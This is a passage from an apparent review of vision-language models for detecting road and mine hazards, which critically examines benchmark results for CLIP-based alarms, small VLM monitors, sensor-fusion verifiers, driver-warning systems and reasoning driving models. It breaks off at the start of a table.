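A perfect system scores 1. A system that never sounds an alarm has *P* = 0, so it can score at most 1 − 1/√2, or 0.293.

| Prompt pair | *P* (hazardous time) | *N* (harmless time) | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low visibility | 0.667 | 0.988 | 0.765 |
| Animal | 0.532 | 0.874 | 0.657 |
| Hazard in general | 0.589 | 0.556 | 0.572 |
| Construction zone | 0.381 | 0.989 | 0.563 |
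| Pedestrian | 0.370 | 0.828 | 0.538 |
| Airborne or falling object | 0.256 | 0.951 | 0.473 |
| Road debris | 0.230 | 0.898 | 0.451 |
| Emergency scene | 0.037 | 0.949 | 0.318 |

The alarm worked best on fog and smoke, which fill the whole frame. The emergency prompt did hardly better than never raising an alarm. Greer and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP scores each frame separately and so cannot tell that a light is flashing. This type of alarm is therefore weakest on debris and stopped emergency vehicles, two of the hazards for which people most want a language layer.

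Greer and colleagues then combined the prompts. When any one of the eight prompts exceeding its threshold was enough to trigger an alarm, the system detected 99 per cent of hazard videos but also raised false alarms in 66 per cent of normal ones. When the general prompt and at least one specific prompt both had to exceed their thresholds, it detected 92 per cent of hazard videos and raised false alarms in 30 per cent of normal ones. The reduction in false alarms seems worth the loss of seven points of recall.

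These percentages count whole videos, however. A single alarm anywhere in a video counts as a detection if the video contains a hazard, even if the alarm comes before the hazard appears, and as a false alarm if it doesn't. The two rules are much closer when measured by overlap in time, with *G* at 0.571 for any prompt and 0.589 for agreement. An hour's drive also gives the system many more chances to make a mistake than a short clip does, so the 70 per cent would not hold over a drive of that length.

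Greer and colleagues chose their thresholds on the same labelled videos they used to report results, trying every value in steps of 0.001 and keeping the one with the highest *G*. They also chose among several wordings by how well each performed. With about 200 hazard videos split among seven types, some of the better scores may be partly due to luck in these choices. *Observe Before You Alert* (2026), a study of driver warnings, describes the usual safeguard of setting each system's threshold on separate validation videos. Greer and colleagues' figures are best read as what their method can achieve when it is tuned using the labels of the test videos.

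Wording made a large difference. For construction zones, the pair "road work ahead" and "a road with nothing unusual" scored 0.564. The pair "construction zone" and "a clear lane with no hazard" scored 0.305, close to what a detector that never reports a hazard can score. The two pairs mean nearly the same thing to a person, and nothing about them shows which will work. A developer needs labelled videos to find out, but CLIP was used largely to avoid needing them.

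It is also unclear what such a score responds to. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) examined a safety score from a smaller CLIP model in simulated control tasks. The score shifted before a collision, but 73 per cent of the shift remained when the researchers kept only the component that all the captions shared, and they found no shift with captions that named collisions. They concluded that the score responded to the general type of scene. Greer and colleagues subtract a "normal" score, which should cancel part of that shared component, so their alarm may be less affected. But their ordinary footage came from outside COOOL, and differences in camera or location could also have helped to separate it from the COOOL footage.

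### A small vision-language model as a monitor

Runwal and colleagues tested Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a model that can answer questions about a scene. NVIDIA made it by further training a Qwen2.5-VL model on robotics and physical reasoning. With seven billion parameters, it is small enough to run on a single high-end graphics card.

Their first test used 1,715 still images of damaged road surfaces and 447 of clean city streets from another dataset. Damaged roads are a poor stand-in for semantic hazards because the damage included long cracks, which few drivers would brake for. In its best configuration, the model flagged 47.0 per cent of the damaged roads, with a precision of 82.8 per cent.

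That precision is less impressive than it sounds because 79 per cent of the images showed damage, so flagging every image would have given a precision of 79 per cent and perfect recall. On Runwal and colleagues' main measure, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), the model scored 60 per cent, while flagging every image would have scored 88 per cent. The false-alarm rate is more informative. The model flagged 38 per cent of the clean streets and 47 per cent of the damaged ones, so it separated the two groups only slightly.

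The results depended heavily on the prompt and on how much the developers had compressed the model. BF16 and NF4 are the 16-bit and 4-bit formats mentioned earlier, and INT8 uses 8 bits per weight. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from Runwal and colleagues' counts.

| Test | Weights | Prompt | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | INT8 | Long | 45.1% | 32.7% |
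| Still images | NF4 | Long | 47.0% | 37.6% |
| Still images | INT8 | Shortened | 12.5% | 41.2% |
| Still images | NF4 | Shortened | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Still images | Either | Minimal | No readable answers | No readable answers |
| Video | BF16 | Three-token answer | 77.3% | 46.7% |
| Video | INT8 | Three-token answer | 75.8% | 45.0% |
| Video | NF4 | Three-token answer | 10.6% | 10.0% |

The long prompt listed types of damage, gave severity thresholds, and required the model to put its reasoning and its answer between separate markers. With the shortened prompt, the 8-bit model flagged clean streets more than three times as often as damaged ones. With the minimal prompt, the researchers' software could not read any of the replies because they all lacked the markers it needed. The resulting F1 of zero reflects this formatting failure and does not measure what the model could recognise in the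 images. On a vehicle, the same failure would still prevent any warning from reaching the driving system.

The BF16 row for video is the earlier worked example, in which precision was 37.8 per cent on clips from the British hazard perception test. The row includes only 66 hazards, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 86 per cent. Its counts add up to 246, but Runwal and colleagues say they processed 224 clips in five-second windows starting two seconds apart. Any clip of seven seconds or more would give at least two windows, so it is unclear what they counted as one judgement.

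On video, the NF4 model flagged 10.6 per cent of hazardous windows (its recall) and 10.0 per cent of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate), so its alarms gave almost no information about whether a window was hazardous. Runwal and colleagues conclude that developers must never use NF4 for video.

The results support testing a compressed model before trusting it, but compression and video may not be the only causes of the failure. On still images, NF4 did as well as INT8 when the prompt was long, but its recall fell to 5.7 per cent when the prompt was short. The video test allowed only three tokens of output, which left no room for reasoning, and NF4 may need to write something out before it answers. INT8 complicates that explanation, since it also did badly on still images with the short prompt but kept its recall on video. Running NF4 on the video clips with the long prompt would help identify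 the cause.

### When nearly every scene is hazardous

In *BD-HazardVLM*, Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) labelled 500 road images from Bangladesh and used them to test three small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and MiniCPM-V-4.6. The test set was again unbalanced. Because 445 of the images contained a hazard, answering "hazard" every time would have scored 89.0 per cent. The models scored 88.0 to 89.2 per cent on whether a hazard was present. Al Maruf and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the other questions as the real test.

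On those questions, the models did worse than a fixed answer would have. The best model named the main hazard correctly in 38.2 per cent of images, while always answering "rickshaw or easybike" (an easybike is a small electric three-wheeler) would have scored 41.0 per cent. Qwen gave that answer for 426 of the 500 images. InternVL was the most accurate on severity, at 61.2 per cent, but it missed all 58 hazards that the annotators had rated as high severity.

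The models did worst on timing. The annotators had marked 404 images as showing a latent risk, one that had not yet developed but could, such as a bus that might hide a pedestrian. The best model chose the right timing in 12.4 per cent of images. MiniCPM called every risk either immediate or both immediate and latent.

Some of this may be disagreement over what counts as an immediate risk. Students labelled the images, with one annotator and then a reviewer for each, and it is hard to tell from a single photograph whether a risk is immediate without knowing the car's speed. Still, a monitor that treats every parked bus as an immediate danger would be useless in a crowded street. The images are also a useful check on tests from Europe and North America, because most of the scenes contain something a cautious driver would watch.

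### Training a model on crash footage

All these models worked zero-shot or close to it. Bhat, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AutoDrive*, measured how much training on the task helps. They asked models to sort four- to six-second dashcam clips from the company Nexar into collisions, near-collisions and normal driving. The test set had 66 clips of each.

They began with Cosmos-Reason1, the model that Runwal and colleagues had used as a monitor. Before the extra training, it identified none of the 66 collisions and called 187 of the 198 clips normal. The same model had raised an alarm in more than half of the windows from the British clips. The two tests used different footage and different questions, with one team asking for "Anomaly" or "Normal" and the other offering three kinds of event. A VLM's tendency to raise an alarm evidently depends on the question and the footage as well as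 the model, so a false-alarm rate from one set-up is a weak guide to the rate in another.

After training, the model identified 54.5 per cent of the collisions, and 94.7 per cent of the clips it labelled as collisions were collisions. In many of its remaining errors, it confused collisions with near-collisions. When both are counted as dangerous events, it flagged about 85 per cent of them and 6 per cent of normal clips. NVILA-8B, another VLM that Bhat and colleagues trained on the same footage, flagged about 96 per cent of dangerous events and 3 per cent of normal clips.

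The trained model had some advantages. Bhat and colleagues cut each 40-second video into six or seven overlapping clips before dividing the clips between training and testing. Unless they kept all the clips from each video in the same set, the model may have trained on footage very similar to the test footage. Both sets also came from the same company's dashcams. The task was to recognise events rather than predict them. A clip labelled as a collision includes the impact, so a correct answer could come too late to prevent it.

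In the training experiments, collisions made up only about 1,000 of the 53,000 clips, and a model trained on that natural mixture could not identify any collisions. Repeating the collision clips 15 times and the near-collision clips twice fixed this. Frame rate mattered almost as much. The model classified 41 per cent of clips correctly at one frame per second, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing, and 76 per cent at 30 frames per second. The decisive moments often lasted less than half a second. Runwal and colleagues sampled one frame per second, which may be enough for hazards that develop slowly but would miss much of a sudden one.

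Written reasoning did not help here. The best version of Cosmos-Reason1 was right on 77.3 per cent of clips when it answered directly and 63.1 per cent when it reasoned first. NVILA-8B, whose training included no reasoning examples, reached 86.4 per cent. The training set contained far more direct answers than reasoned ones, so the comparison favours answering directly. Bhat and colleagues expect that more and better reasoning data would narrow the gap. They did not train a network without a language model on the same clips, so the gain could come largely from 53,000 labelled examples, which an ordinary video classifier could also have used.

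### Tests of larger models

The models discussed so far are small or old by the standards of late 2026. A seven-billion-parameter model is closer to what a car can run on board, but it is a poor guide to what the best models can recognise. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of large commercial models on this task. It tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on videos of driving, homes, hospitals and factories.

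Each model worked through a video in three-second windows that started 0.3 seconds apart, with a short written summary of the earlier footage. It could not use later frames. People had marked the first frame at which a warning would be justified and the frame at which the accident began. A warning counted as well timed if it came after the first marked frame and at least one second before the accident began. Zhao and colleagues also included 259 ordinary videos, including 105 driving videos, and removed any clip with even a slight sign of danger.

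Claude Opus 4.7 gave a well-timed first warning in 6.2 per cent of the risky driving videos and at least one false alarm in 81.9 per cent of the safe ones. It did far better on household camera videos, at 56.2 and 22.7 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that household dangers, such as a fall or a fire, look unusual, while the seconds before a crash look much like ordinary traffic. To tell a coming crash from ordinary traffic, a model has to work out where each vehicle is going.

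Most failures on driving videos were warnings that came too early, which happened in 72 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's videos and 90 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The scoring is harsh on early warnings, because a single one makes the whole video count as a failure and annotators were told to mark the start of the risk late when in doubt. Some of the early warnings may have been sensible caution, but that does not explain the results on safe driving videos, where Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 38.9 false warnings per clip.

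Across all the settings, the models that warned correctly more often also raised more false alarms, with a correlation of 0.64. Zhao and colleagues infer from this that the models differ mainly in how readily they warn, and much less in how well they recognise danger. About 43 per cent of well-timed warnings named the wrong danger, for example a pedestrian on a crossing when the threat was a car running a red light, and a test that counted only alarms would have scored these warnings as correct.

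The results may slightly overstate Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance, because Zhao and colleagues used it and a large Qwen model to decide which risky videos were suitable for the test. Even so, its first warning was both well timed and correct about the danger in only 20.0 per cent of risky videos across all four settings, the highest score of the 13.

Newer models may do better, but tests of them on this task are scarce. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, published in November 2026, covers 25 models, but the only commercial ones are Gemini 3 Flash and an August 2025 version of GPT-5. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but on steering a Toyota Corolla slowly around cones in a parking lot. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt. The course included no sudden hazards, such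 as a child running after a ball.

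## The same detection system with and without a language layer

To measure how much a language layer adds to a working detection system, researchers need to run the system on the same scenes with and without the layer. Few such paired tests exist, and in most of them something else changed along with the language layer.

### Choosing among boxes that detectors proposed

VeriFuse, which Lin and colleagues published in September 2026, has the most detailed paired test. It merges a vehicle's detections with a roadside unit's and works in five steps.

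1. One detector on the vehicle and one at the roadside each propose 3D boxes. Software pairs the boxes that probably show the same car. A box that only the vehicle reported skips the VLM and stays as it is.
2. The software makes variants of every other box by shifting, turning and resizing it slightly. It varies the roadside boxes more than the vehicle's. It also blends paired boxes, and keeps at most 16 candidates for each car.
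3. A frozen VLM, meaning one with no further training for this task, receives a view of the sensor points from above with the candidates drawn on it, and camera crops where they exist. It selects a candidate that fits, asks to refine one that nearly fits, or, if only the roadside unit reported the object, rejects it.
4. To refine a box, the VLM names the kind of error and picks a correction from a fixed menu. Ordinary code then looks up the numbers and moves the box. The centre can never end up more than 0.75 metres from where the vehicle's detector put it, or 1.5 metres from where the roadside detector did.
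5. The same VLM looks at the corrected box and accepts it or falls back. If it falls back, the vehicle's original box returns. A box from the roadside unit alone survives only if its confidence is high enough.

The main measure is average precision. As the confidence threshold falls, a detector finds more real objects but also raises more false alarms, which traces a curve of precision against recall. Average precision is the area under that curve, so a detector that found half the cars with no false alarms and never found the rest would score 0.5. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 50 per cent (AP50) or 70 per cent (AP70) of the volume the two boxes cover together. Under AP70, a sideways error of 32 centimetres is enough to make the box for a 1.8-metre-wide car count as a miss.

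The table gives results for 544 test frames. The vehicle-side columns use labels made for the vehicle's own view, and the other columns use joint labels for the vehicle and the roadside unit.

| System | Vehicle-side AP50 / AP70 | Joint AP50 / AP70 | Recall at 0.5 false alarms per frame | False alarms per frame at its own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle detector alone | 0.636 / 0.528 | 0.456 / 0.312 | 0.477 | 0.37 |
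| Both detectors, simple merging | 0.620 / 0.515 | 0.476 / 0.327 | 0.468 | 0.90 |
| Both detectors, learned selector | 0.632 / 0.532 | 0.483 / 0.337 | 0.484 | 0.96 |
| Both detectors, VLM may select or reject | 0.639 / 0.542 | 0.486 / 0.342 | 0.504 | 0.84 |
| Both detectors, VLM may also refine | 0.646 / 0.557 | 0.494 / 0.357 | 0.520 | 0.79 |

The full system raised vehicle-side AP50 by 0.010 and AP70 by 0.029 over the vehicle's detector alone. The larger gain at the stricter threshold suggests that VeriFuse mostly placed boxes more accurately and found few extra cars. False alarms more than doubled, from 0.37 to 0.79 per frame, because the roadside unit added its own boxes.

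The learned selector is a better baseline for judging the VLM than the vehicle detector, which lacked the full system's second set of sensors. Lin and colleagues trained the selector, a small model with no language component, to rank the proposed boxes and discard unsupported ones. The recall column allows a fair comparison because it holds false alarms at half of one per frame. Adding the roadside unit and the selector raised recall by 0.7 points over the vehicle alone. Replacing the selector with the VLM and its corrections added another 3.6 points.

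This is the best evidence so far that a VLM can raise recall without raising false alarms, but it doesn't show that language caused the improvement. The selector used only confidence scores and box geometry, while the VLM also received images. A small image classifier trained on the same crops might have done as well. The VLM returned a candidate number, a code and a short summary, and the software did nothing with the summary except log it.

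The selector may also have been weaker than it needed to be. In a second comparison, Lin and colleagues gave every method the same full pool of candidates and turned refinement off. When a real car was present, the VLM picked a box with at least 50 per cent overlap 83.6 per cent of the time, against 73.5 per cent for the selector and 59.8 per cent for taking the most confident box. But the selector's joint AP50 was lower with this larger pool (0.476) than with the original boxes alone (0.483). The VLM's AP50 without refinement is 0.003 above the selector's better result, a difference that could easily be noise in a test of 544 frames.

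The evidence for the refinement step is clearer. Lin and colleagues examined cars for which no initial candidate reached 50 per cent overlap. The VLM recovered 54.8 per cent of these cars when it chose from the fixed menu of corrections, but only 9.1 per cent when it had to write the box's coordinates itself, which made the boxes worse on average. Engineers who add a VLM to a detector therefore have good reason to let it choose among existing measurements rather than produce its own.

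The test provides limited evidence about hazard detection. The detectors had one class, "car", so the test included no fallen ladders or misleading billboards, and the VLM never had to judge whether anything was dangerous. Lin and colleagues also removed the 56 frames that contained no other vehicle. Every box on those frames would have been a false alarm, so the false-alarm figures leave out empty roads. VeriFuse also cannot add an object that neither detector proposed, so it could not have helped with the hazards for which developers most want a language layer.

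### Checking for work zones with CLIP

A second paired test is closer to a semantic hazard, since a work zone is a situation rather than a single object. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that alerts a driver or a vehicle when it has entered a work zone. A model from the widely used YOLO family detects signs, cones, construction vehicles and workers. The software averages the highest confidence from each of these four groups into a score, *Y*.

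If *Y* exceeds 0.45, the system also asks CLIP how well the whole frame matches the phrase "active construction site". It then blends the two scores:

fused score = 0.6*Y* + 0.4*C*

where *C* is CLIP's score. Two further steps involve no language. The system smooths the fused score over time, and it uses separate thresholds for entering and leaving a work zone (0.70 and 0.45), so that a score hovering near one value doesn't switch the warning on and off.

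Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues report, as a preliminary result, that their whole system made 84.6 per cent fewer false detections than the detector alone. Their later ablation adds one component at a time to show how much each contributes, and the total reduction there is smaller.

| Configuration | F1 for work-zone events | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 76.9% | 12.3 |
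| With CLIP check | 85.6% | 7.8 |
| With separate entry and exit thresholds | 89.4% | 5.1 |
| With smoothing (full system) | 91.2% | 4.2 |

In this table, the full system cut false alarms by 66 per cent and the CLIP check alone by 37 per cent. The preliminary result and this table use different baselines. The preliminary result left 2.6 false alarms per hour, so the detector alone must have produced about 17, not 12.3. The detector's training could also account for some of the improvement. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues repeatedly retrained it on background scenes that it had confidently mistaken for work zones, and the ablation does not include the detector without that retraining.

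Even the 37 per cent may overstate CLIP's contribution. Because CLIP came first in the sequence, its share includes any false alarms that the later steps would also have removed. The blending formula would remove many false alarms even if CLIP's scores carried no information. If CLIP gave every frame a score of 0.3, for example, the detector's own score would have to reach 0.97 for the fused score to pass 0.70, which would act like a much higher threshold. Running the detector alone at several thresholds would show how much of the improvement this explains, but the ablation gives only one setting.

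The ablation also reports no separate recall, so it doesn't show whether the CLIP check made the system miss any work zones. In the final evaluation, on 490 labelled video sequences, the full system detected 96.5 per cent of work zones, and 68.7 per cent of its alarms were correct. These figures imply an F1 of about 80 per cent, well below the 91.2 per cent in the ablation. An event counted as detected if the alarm overlapped it at all. The system's estimate of when the vehicle entered the work zone was off by 4.7 seconds on average.

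That may be good enough for a speed-limit warning. The result is credible evidence that comparing a frame with a phrase can help filter out a detector's false alarms. Like the earlier CLIP alarm, the filter involves no reasoning in language.

### Pipelines in which the language model only writes descriptions

Some systems include a language model that has no part in detection. *Unseen Hazard Recognition in Autonomous Driving Using Vision–Language and Sensor-Based Temporal Models* (2026) describes a pipeline for the COOOL dashcam videos that combines the YOLO11x detector with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its abstract reports that the detector reached a recall of 72.6 per cent on rare hazards and that modelling the sequence of frames "improves hazard recall to 71.8%", which is a lower figure. The body of the article describes the two figures as comparable and says that the sequence model mainly made detections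 steadier from frame to frame.

The 72.6 per cent figure is for YOLO11x alone, and the 71.8 per cent figure is for YOLO11x with a small recurrent network, a model that processes frames in order. GPT-4o contributed to neither figure. The language model (gpt-4o-mini, according to the methods section) received a text list of detected objects, their positions and the lane lines, and wrote a description. The researchers instructed it to describe only what was on the list and did not use its output in any decision. Human checkers judged 78 per cent of the descriptions factually consistent.

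The article gives no false-alarm rate for hazards, so its two recall figures are weak evidence of how well the detector works. They cannot support any claim about language models, because removing GPT-4o would not change either figure.

Other COOOL papers describe systems with the same design. *Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the system that came second of 32 teams in the original competition. It identified hazards using objects' proximity and the output of an image classifier, then used a VLM called Molmo to name them. Hatami, Shoman and Sartipi (2025), in *Open-World Hazard Detection and Captioning for Autonomous Driving*, narrowed the search with estimates of depth and road position, measured the driver's reactions from motion in the image, and used a VLM to write the captions. Captions can be useful to drivers or investigators, and the competition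 awarded points for them. But when a paper of this kind reports better hazard detection from a "vision-language" pipeline, the improvement usually comes from components other than the VLM.

### Adding a language model to safety rules in a mine

The largest gain in any of these paired tests comes from outside road traffic. In *From 3D Perception to Safety Reasoning*, Ranasinghe, Raval and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for underground coal mines, where people work close to heavy machinery in poor light. A laser scanner and camera produce a coloured 3D model of the tunnel. A specialised network labels the people, machines and structures in the model, and software then lists each object with its distance and movement.

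Two layers check that list. The first consists of five fixed rules, for example that nobody may be within 1.5 metres of an active machine. The second is Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only language model, which reads ten seconds of the list at a time and looks for dangers the rules don't cover.

Ranasinghe and colleagues staged 115 hazards, some in a simulator and others by inserting scanned people and vehicles into scans of real tunnels. The rules alone detected 65 (57 per cent). Adding the language model raised the total to 87 (76 per cent), and also adding a step that retrieved similar past scenes raised it to 107 (93 per cent).

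The five rules caught all 65 hazards within their scope, but the test also included 50 hazards outside it, which the rules were bound to miss. Those 50 included five cases of a worker lying or standing motionless for a long time and five of a worker staying too long in a danger zone. A programmer could cover both with a timer. The experiment therefore shows what a language model adds to these five rules, but doesn't show how it compares with a longer list of rules. The language model may still have a real advantage, because nobody had to foresee each kind of hazard and write a rule for it.

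The language model itself caught 22 of the 25 hazards that it could have recognised from the current scene. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 96 per cent. The researchers also chose this model, Qwen2.5-3B, because it did best on those same 25 hazards, of which two other models caught 19 and 16. Two of Qwen's three misses were apparently replies that the software couldn't parse, the same kind of failure that Runwal and colleagues had with their shortest prompt.

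The main gap in the results is the lack of a false-alarm figure for the language model. About 95 per cent of the test stream was normal operation, which Ranasinghe and colleagues included to measure false alarms, but they report only that the rules raised none. A model that called every scene dangerous would also have caught the extra hazards, so the rise from 65 to 87 doesn't establish a net gain.

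As shown earlier, a text-only model can't respond to an object missing from its list. The mine system partly avoids this problem by adding an entry for any region the labelling network can't label confidently. In real tunnels, these entries were roof bolts, which the network had no label for. The language model identified them correctly from their arrangement along the roof, then flagged a stretch with fewer bolts as a possible weakness. This test was unplanned, and Ranasinghe and colleagues do not say whether the roof there was weak. A driving system could pass on unlabelled regions in the same way, which would give a language model some information about an object the detector can't label, such as a mattress.

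The assessments would have to be faster for use in cars. Each took 6.7 seconds, which suits people and machines moving at walking pace, but a car at 44 miles per hour covers about 130 metres in that time.

### A warning system with language and one without

*Observe Before You Alert*, which introduces the driver-warning system VLAlert, compares two whole systems on real dashcam video. The comparison is not strictly paired, because it does not test one system with and without language, but both systems were trained on the same 6,406 clips and evaluated on the same validation videos.

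VLAlert builds on a Qwen3-VL model with four billion parameters. Once a second, it takes in eight frames and writes a few words of safety evidence about each, such as "lead truck brakes hard, gap closing fast". Two small networks then estimate the danger and choose between staying silent, observing further and alerting the driver. They use the model's internal values from the point where it writes these words, not the words themselves.

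The rival system, Open-BADAS, uses no language. It builds on V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, and adds a small network that estimates the chance of a collision. *BADAS* (2025) introduced Open-BADAS as the public version of a system from the dashcam company Nexar.

| Measure | VLAlert | Open-BADAS |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous videos with an alert | 0.884 | 0.882 |
| AUROC, per second of video | 0.689 | 0.610 |
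| Precision, per second of video | 0.188 | 0.184 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.648 | 0.581 |
| Average precision at different times before the accident | 0.503 | 0.512 |

AUROC is the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen dangerous second a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. VLAlert scores clearly higher on both measures, but the two systems alerted the driver in almost exactly the same share of dangerous videos.

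The paper doesn't report false-alarm rates, but they can be estimated from its other scores. VLAlert flagged roughly 71 per cent of the seconds that called for a warning and 41 per cent of the rest, while Open-BADAS flagged about 55 and 39 per cent. These figures are approximate because the two systems' published scores imply slightly different proportions of dangerous and harmless seconds. VLAlert seems to have been better at recognising dangerous seconds, but either system would probably be intolerable in a car at these settings.

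However, VLAlert scored lowest of the six systems tested on the measure in the table's last row, which is the usual one in research on anticipating accidents. The paper argues that this measure ignores the need to pick one threshold and avoid nuisance alerts. That objection is fair, but the ranking then depends on the choice of measure.

The second test used 221 clips in which a person had taken over from a driver-assistance system for safety reasons. VLAlert raised an alert in the last five seconds before the takeover in 88.7 per cent of clips, compared with 74.2 per cent for Open-BADAS. Every clip contained a takeover, so the test gives no false-alarm rate. An alarm that fired at random in 40 per cent of seconds would go off at least once in five seconds 92 per cent of the time. That comparison is rough, because real alarms come in runs and both systems may have alerted less often on these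 clips than on the validation videos. But without harmless clips from the same source, the 14.5-point gap could mean that VLAlert detects hazards better or only that it alerts more often.

Language is only one of several differences between the two systems.

| | VLAlert | Open-BADAS |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Image and text model | Video model |
| Text in training | About 640,000 short descriptions, most of them written by another language model | None |
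| Labels | Silent, observe, alert | Danger or no danger |
| Frames | Spacing changes with the system's last decision | Fixed spacing |
| Training | Adapted the language layers, then trained two added networks | Trained only a small added network |

Any of these could have produced the lead in AUROC. The labels probably contributed a little. When the researchers merged "observe" into one of the other two categories, AUROC fell from 0.734 to 0.726 or 0.705, depending on the category. More training data can also produce gains as large without any language. According to *BADAS*, expanding the training set from 1,500 to 40,000 videos with the same architecture raised AUROC from 0.77 to 0.87 on one public dataset and from 0.87 to 0.99 on another, but by only 0.02 and 0.03 on two more.

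A language model is evidently not enough by itself. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a general-purpose VLM, on the same task without extra training. Its AUROC was 0.568, below those of Open-BADAS and two older video networks, and it anticipated 3.2 per cent of the takeovers.

One of VLAlert's ablations tests the role of language more directly. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal values from different places in its output. Values from the evidence text gave an AUROC of 0.894, against 0.760 for values from a random stretch of the same output. These scores are much higher than the full system's, probably because the classifier trained on part of the validation set. Values taken only from the marker that opens each piece of evidence, before the model had written any of it, gave 0.882, so most of the useful information was already present at that point.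 The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of writing, because the model had already written about the first frame by the time it reached the second.

Nexar's researchers got the opposite result in *Beyond the Beep* (2026), which introduces the next version of BADAS. They trained two VLMs on collision footage and descriptions of it, then compared them with their own video model. They asked one VLM, NVIDIA's small Cosmos-Reason2, whether a collision was coming and used the probability of a "yes" as its score. The other, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote its estimate as a number. They concluded that a video model trained to predict how a scene develops suits collision anticipation better than a VLM does.

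The comparison with Cosmos-Reason2 is more closely matched than VLAlert's in one respect, because Cosmos-Reason2 was trained on the same dataset as the video model. But the two models differed in architecture, size and how they produced a score. In both papers, the researchers' own system performed better, and developers usually tune their own system more carefully than its rivals, so neither result settles whether language helps. Open-BADAS is also no longer a strong baseline, since its successors include the version in *Beyond the Beep* and *BADAS-3.0* (November 2026).

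### Vision-language models in place of detectors

In the comparison described earlier, Zhou and colleagues also replaced one system with another, testing ten VLMs against two detectors. Their images come from a collection built around safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the conditions, such as when glare hides a pedestrian.

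The VLMs' overall result depended on the ruler marks drawn on the images. With the marks, the best system depended on the kind of difficulty. In real rain, snow and fog, Gemini 3 led both detectors on recall and on average precision at 50 per cent overlap. On photographs with artificial effects added, the older detector, YOLOv5, had the highest average precision, and the newer one, RT-DETRv4, had the highest recall. Gemini 3 led again on unusual objects, such as overturned trucks. RT-DETRv4 drew slightly tighter boxes overall, scoring 0.420 against 0.407 when Zhou and colleagues averaged over stricter overlap requirements.

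The lead on unusual objects is the result most relevant to hazard detection, but it is limited evidence about open vocabulary because the prompt restricted the VLMs to a fixed list of 11 classes, from cars to traffic cones. The test therefore covers familiar classes in unfamiliar states, such as an overturned truck, but not objects outside the list, such as a mattress, which would have had no valid label. The VLMs also had to mark whether each object was critical to safety, which is the kind of judgement developers hope language models will supply, but the published scores cover only the boxes and their classes.

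Zhou and colleagues recommend using VLMs as a "safety validator" alongside a detector, partly because VLMs are too slow to replace one. They did not test this combination, but they already had boxes from Gemini 3 and RT-DETRv4 for the same 1,126 frames. They could have measured its benefit without running either model again by counting the objects that RT-DETRv4 missed and Gemini 3 found, and the false boxes Gemini 3 would have added.

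## Does written reasoning change what a driving model does?

A driving vision-language-action (VLA) model usually describes the scene briefly in writing before it produces a path. Better reasoning about hazards should make the driving safer only if the path depends on that text. Researchers have tested this by training models with and without written reasoning, by switching the writing off, and by changing the text while the model runs. Most of these tests score the planned path and few measure how many hazards a model recognises, so most of the evidence about hazard detection is indirect.

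### Models trained with and without written reasoning

NVIDIA reported some of the best-known gains for its Alpamayo-R1 model. Its developers paired 700,000 video segments with short texts that link a driving decision to its causes. They then fine-tuned three versions of the same base model. The first produces only a path, the second also names the manoeuvre, such as braking or steering left, and the third writes the reasoning before the path.

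Each version proposed six paths for every scene. The scores in *Alpamayo-R1* are the average distance, over six seconds, between the human driver's path and the closest of the six.

| Test | Path only | Manoeuvre and path | Written reasoning and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes, 0.5 billion parameters, no route given | 0.971 m | 0.988 m | 0.955 m |
| Ordinary scenes, 3 billion parameters, no route given | 0.976 m | 0.927 m | 0.908 m |
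| Ordinary scenes, 0.5 billion parameters, route given | 0.834 m | 0.821 m | 0.794 m |
| Difficult scenes, 0.5 billion parameters, route given | 0.994 m | 0.928 m | 0.868 m |

Written reasoning gave the lowest error in every row of the table. Its gain over the path-only version was largest in difficult scenes, at nearly 13 per cent, but a version that named the manoeuvre without explaining its causes achieved about half of that gain. In simulation, the model with written reasoning left the road 35 per cent less often than a path-only version and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. The simulation covered only 75 scenarios of 20 seconds each, so those percentages may be based on a few events.

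The scoring may also favour a model that writes out its reasoning. If the model writes "yield" in one attempt and "proceed" in another, its six paths will spread out more, and the closest of them will tend to be nearer the human path even if a typical path is no better. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of training on reasoning from the effect of writing it during the test, because the same version did both.

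Developers of other driving VLAs report larger gains. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 171 papers on reasoning in driving models, including one on AutoDrive-R², which writes, criticises and revises its reasoning. AutoDrive-R² had an average path error of 0.19 metres, against 1.45 metres for its base model. A gap that wide probably reflects general driving training as well as the reasoning.

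In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) found no gain from written reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 write the reasoning for about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a collection of real driving logs. GPT-4.1 received the true positions of nearby objects and the path the human driver took, so the texts were unusually accurate. They then fine-tuned several versions of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model, each time leaving out one kind of information. In the table, "Motion and route data" means the car's speed, past positions and navigation goal, all given as text.

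| What the model worked with | Closed-loop score (of 100) | Collisions within 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
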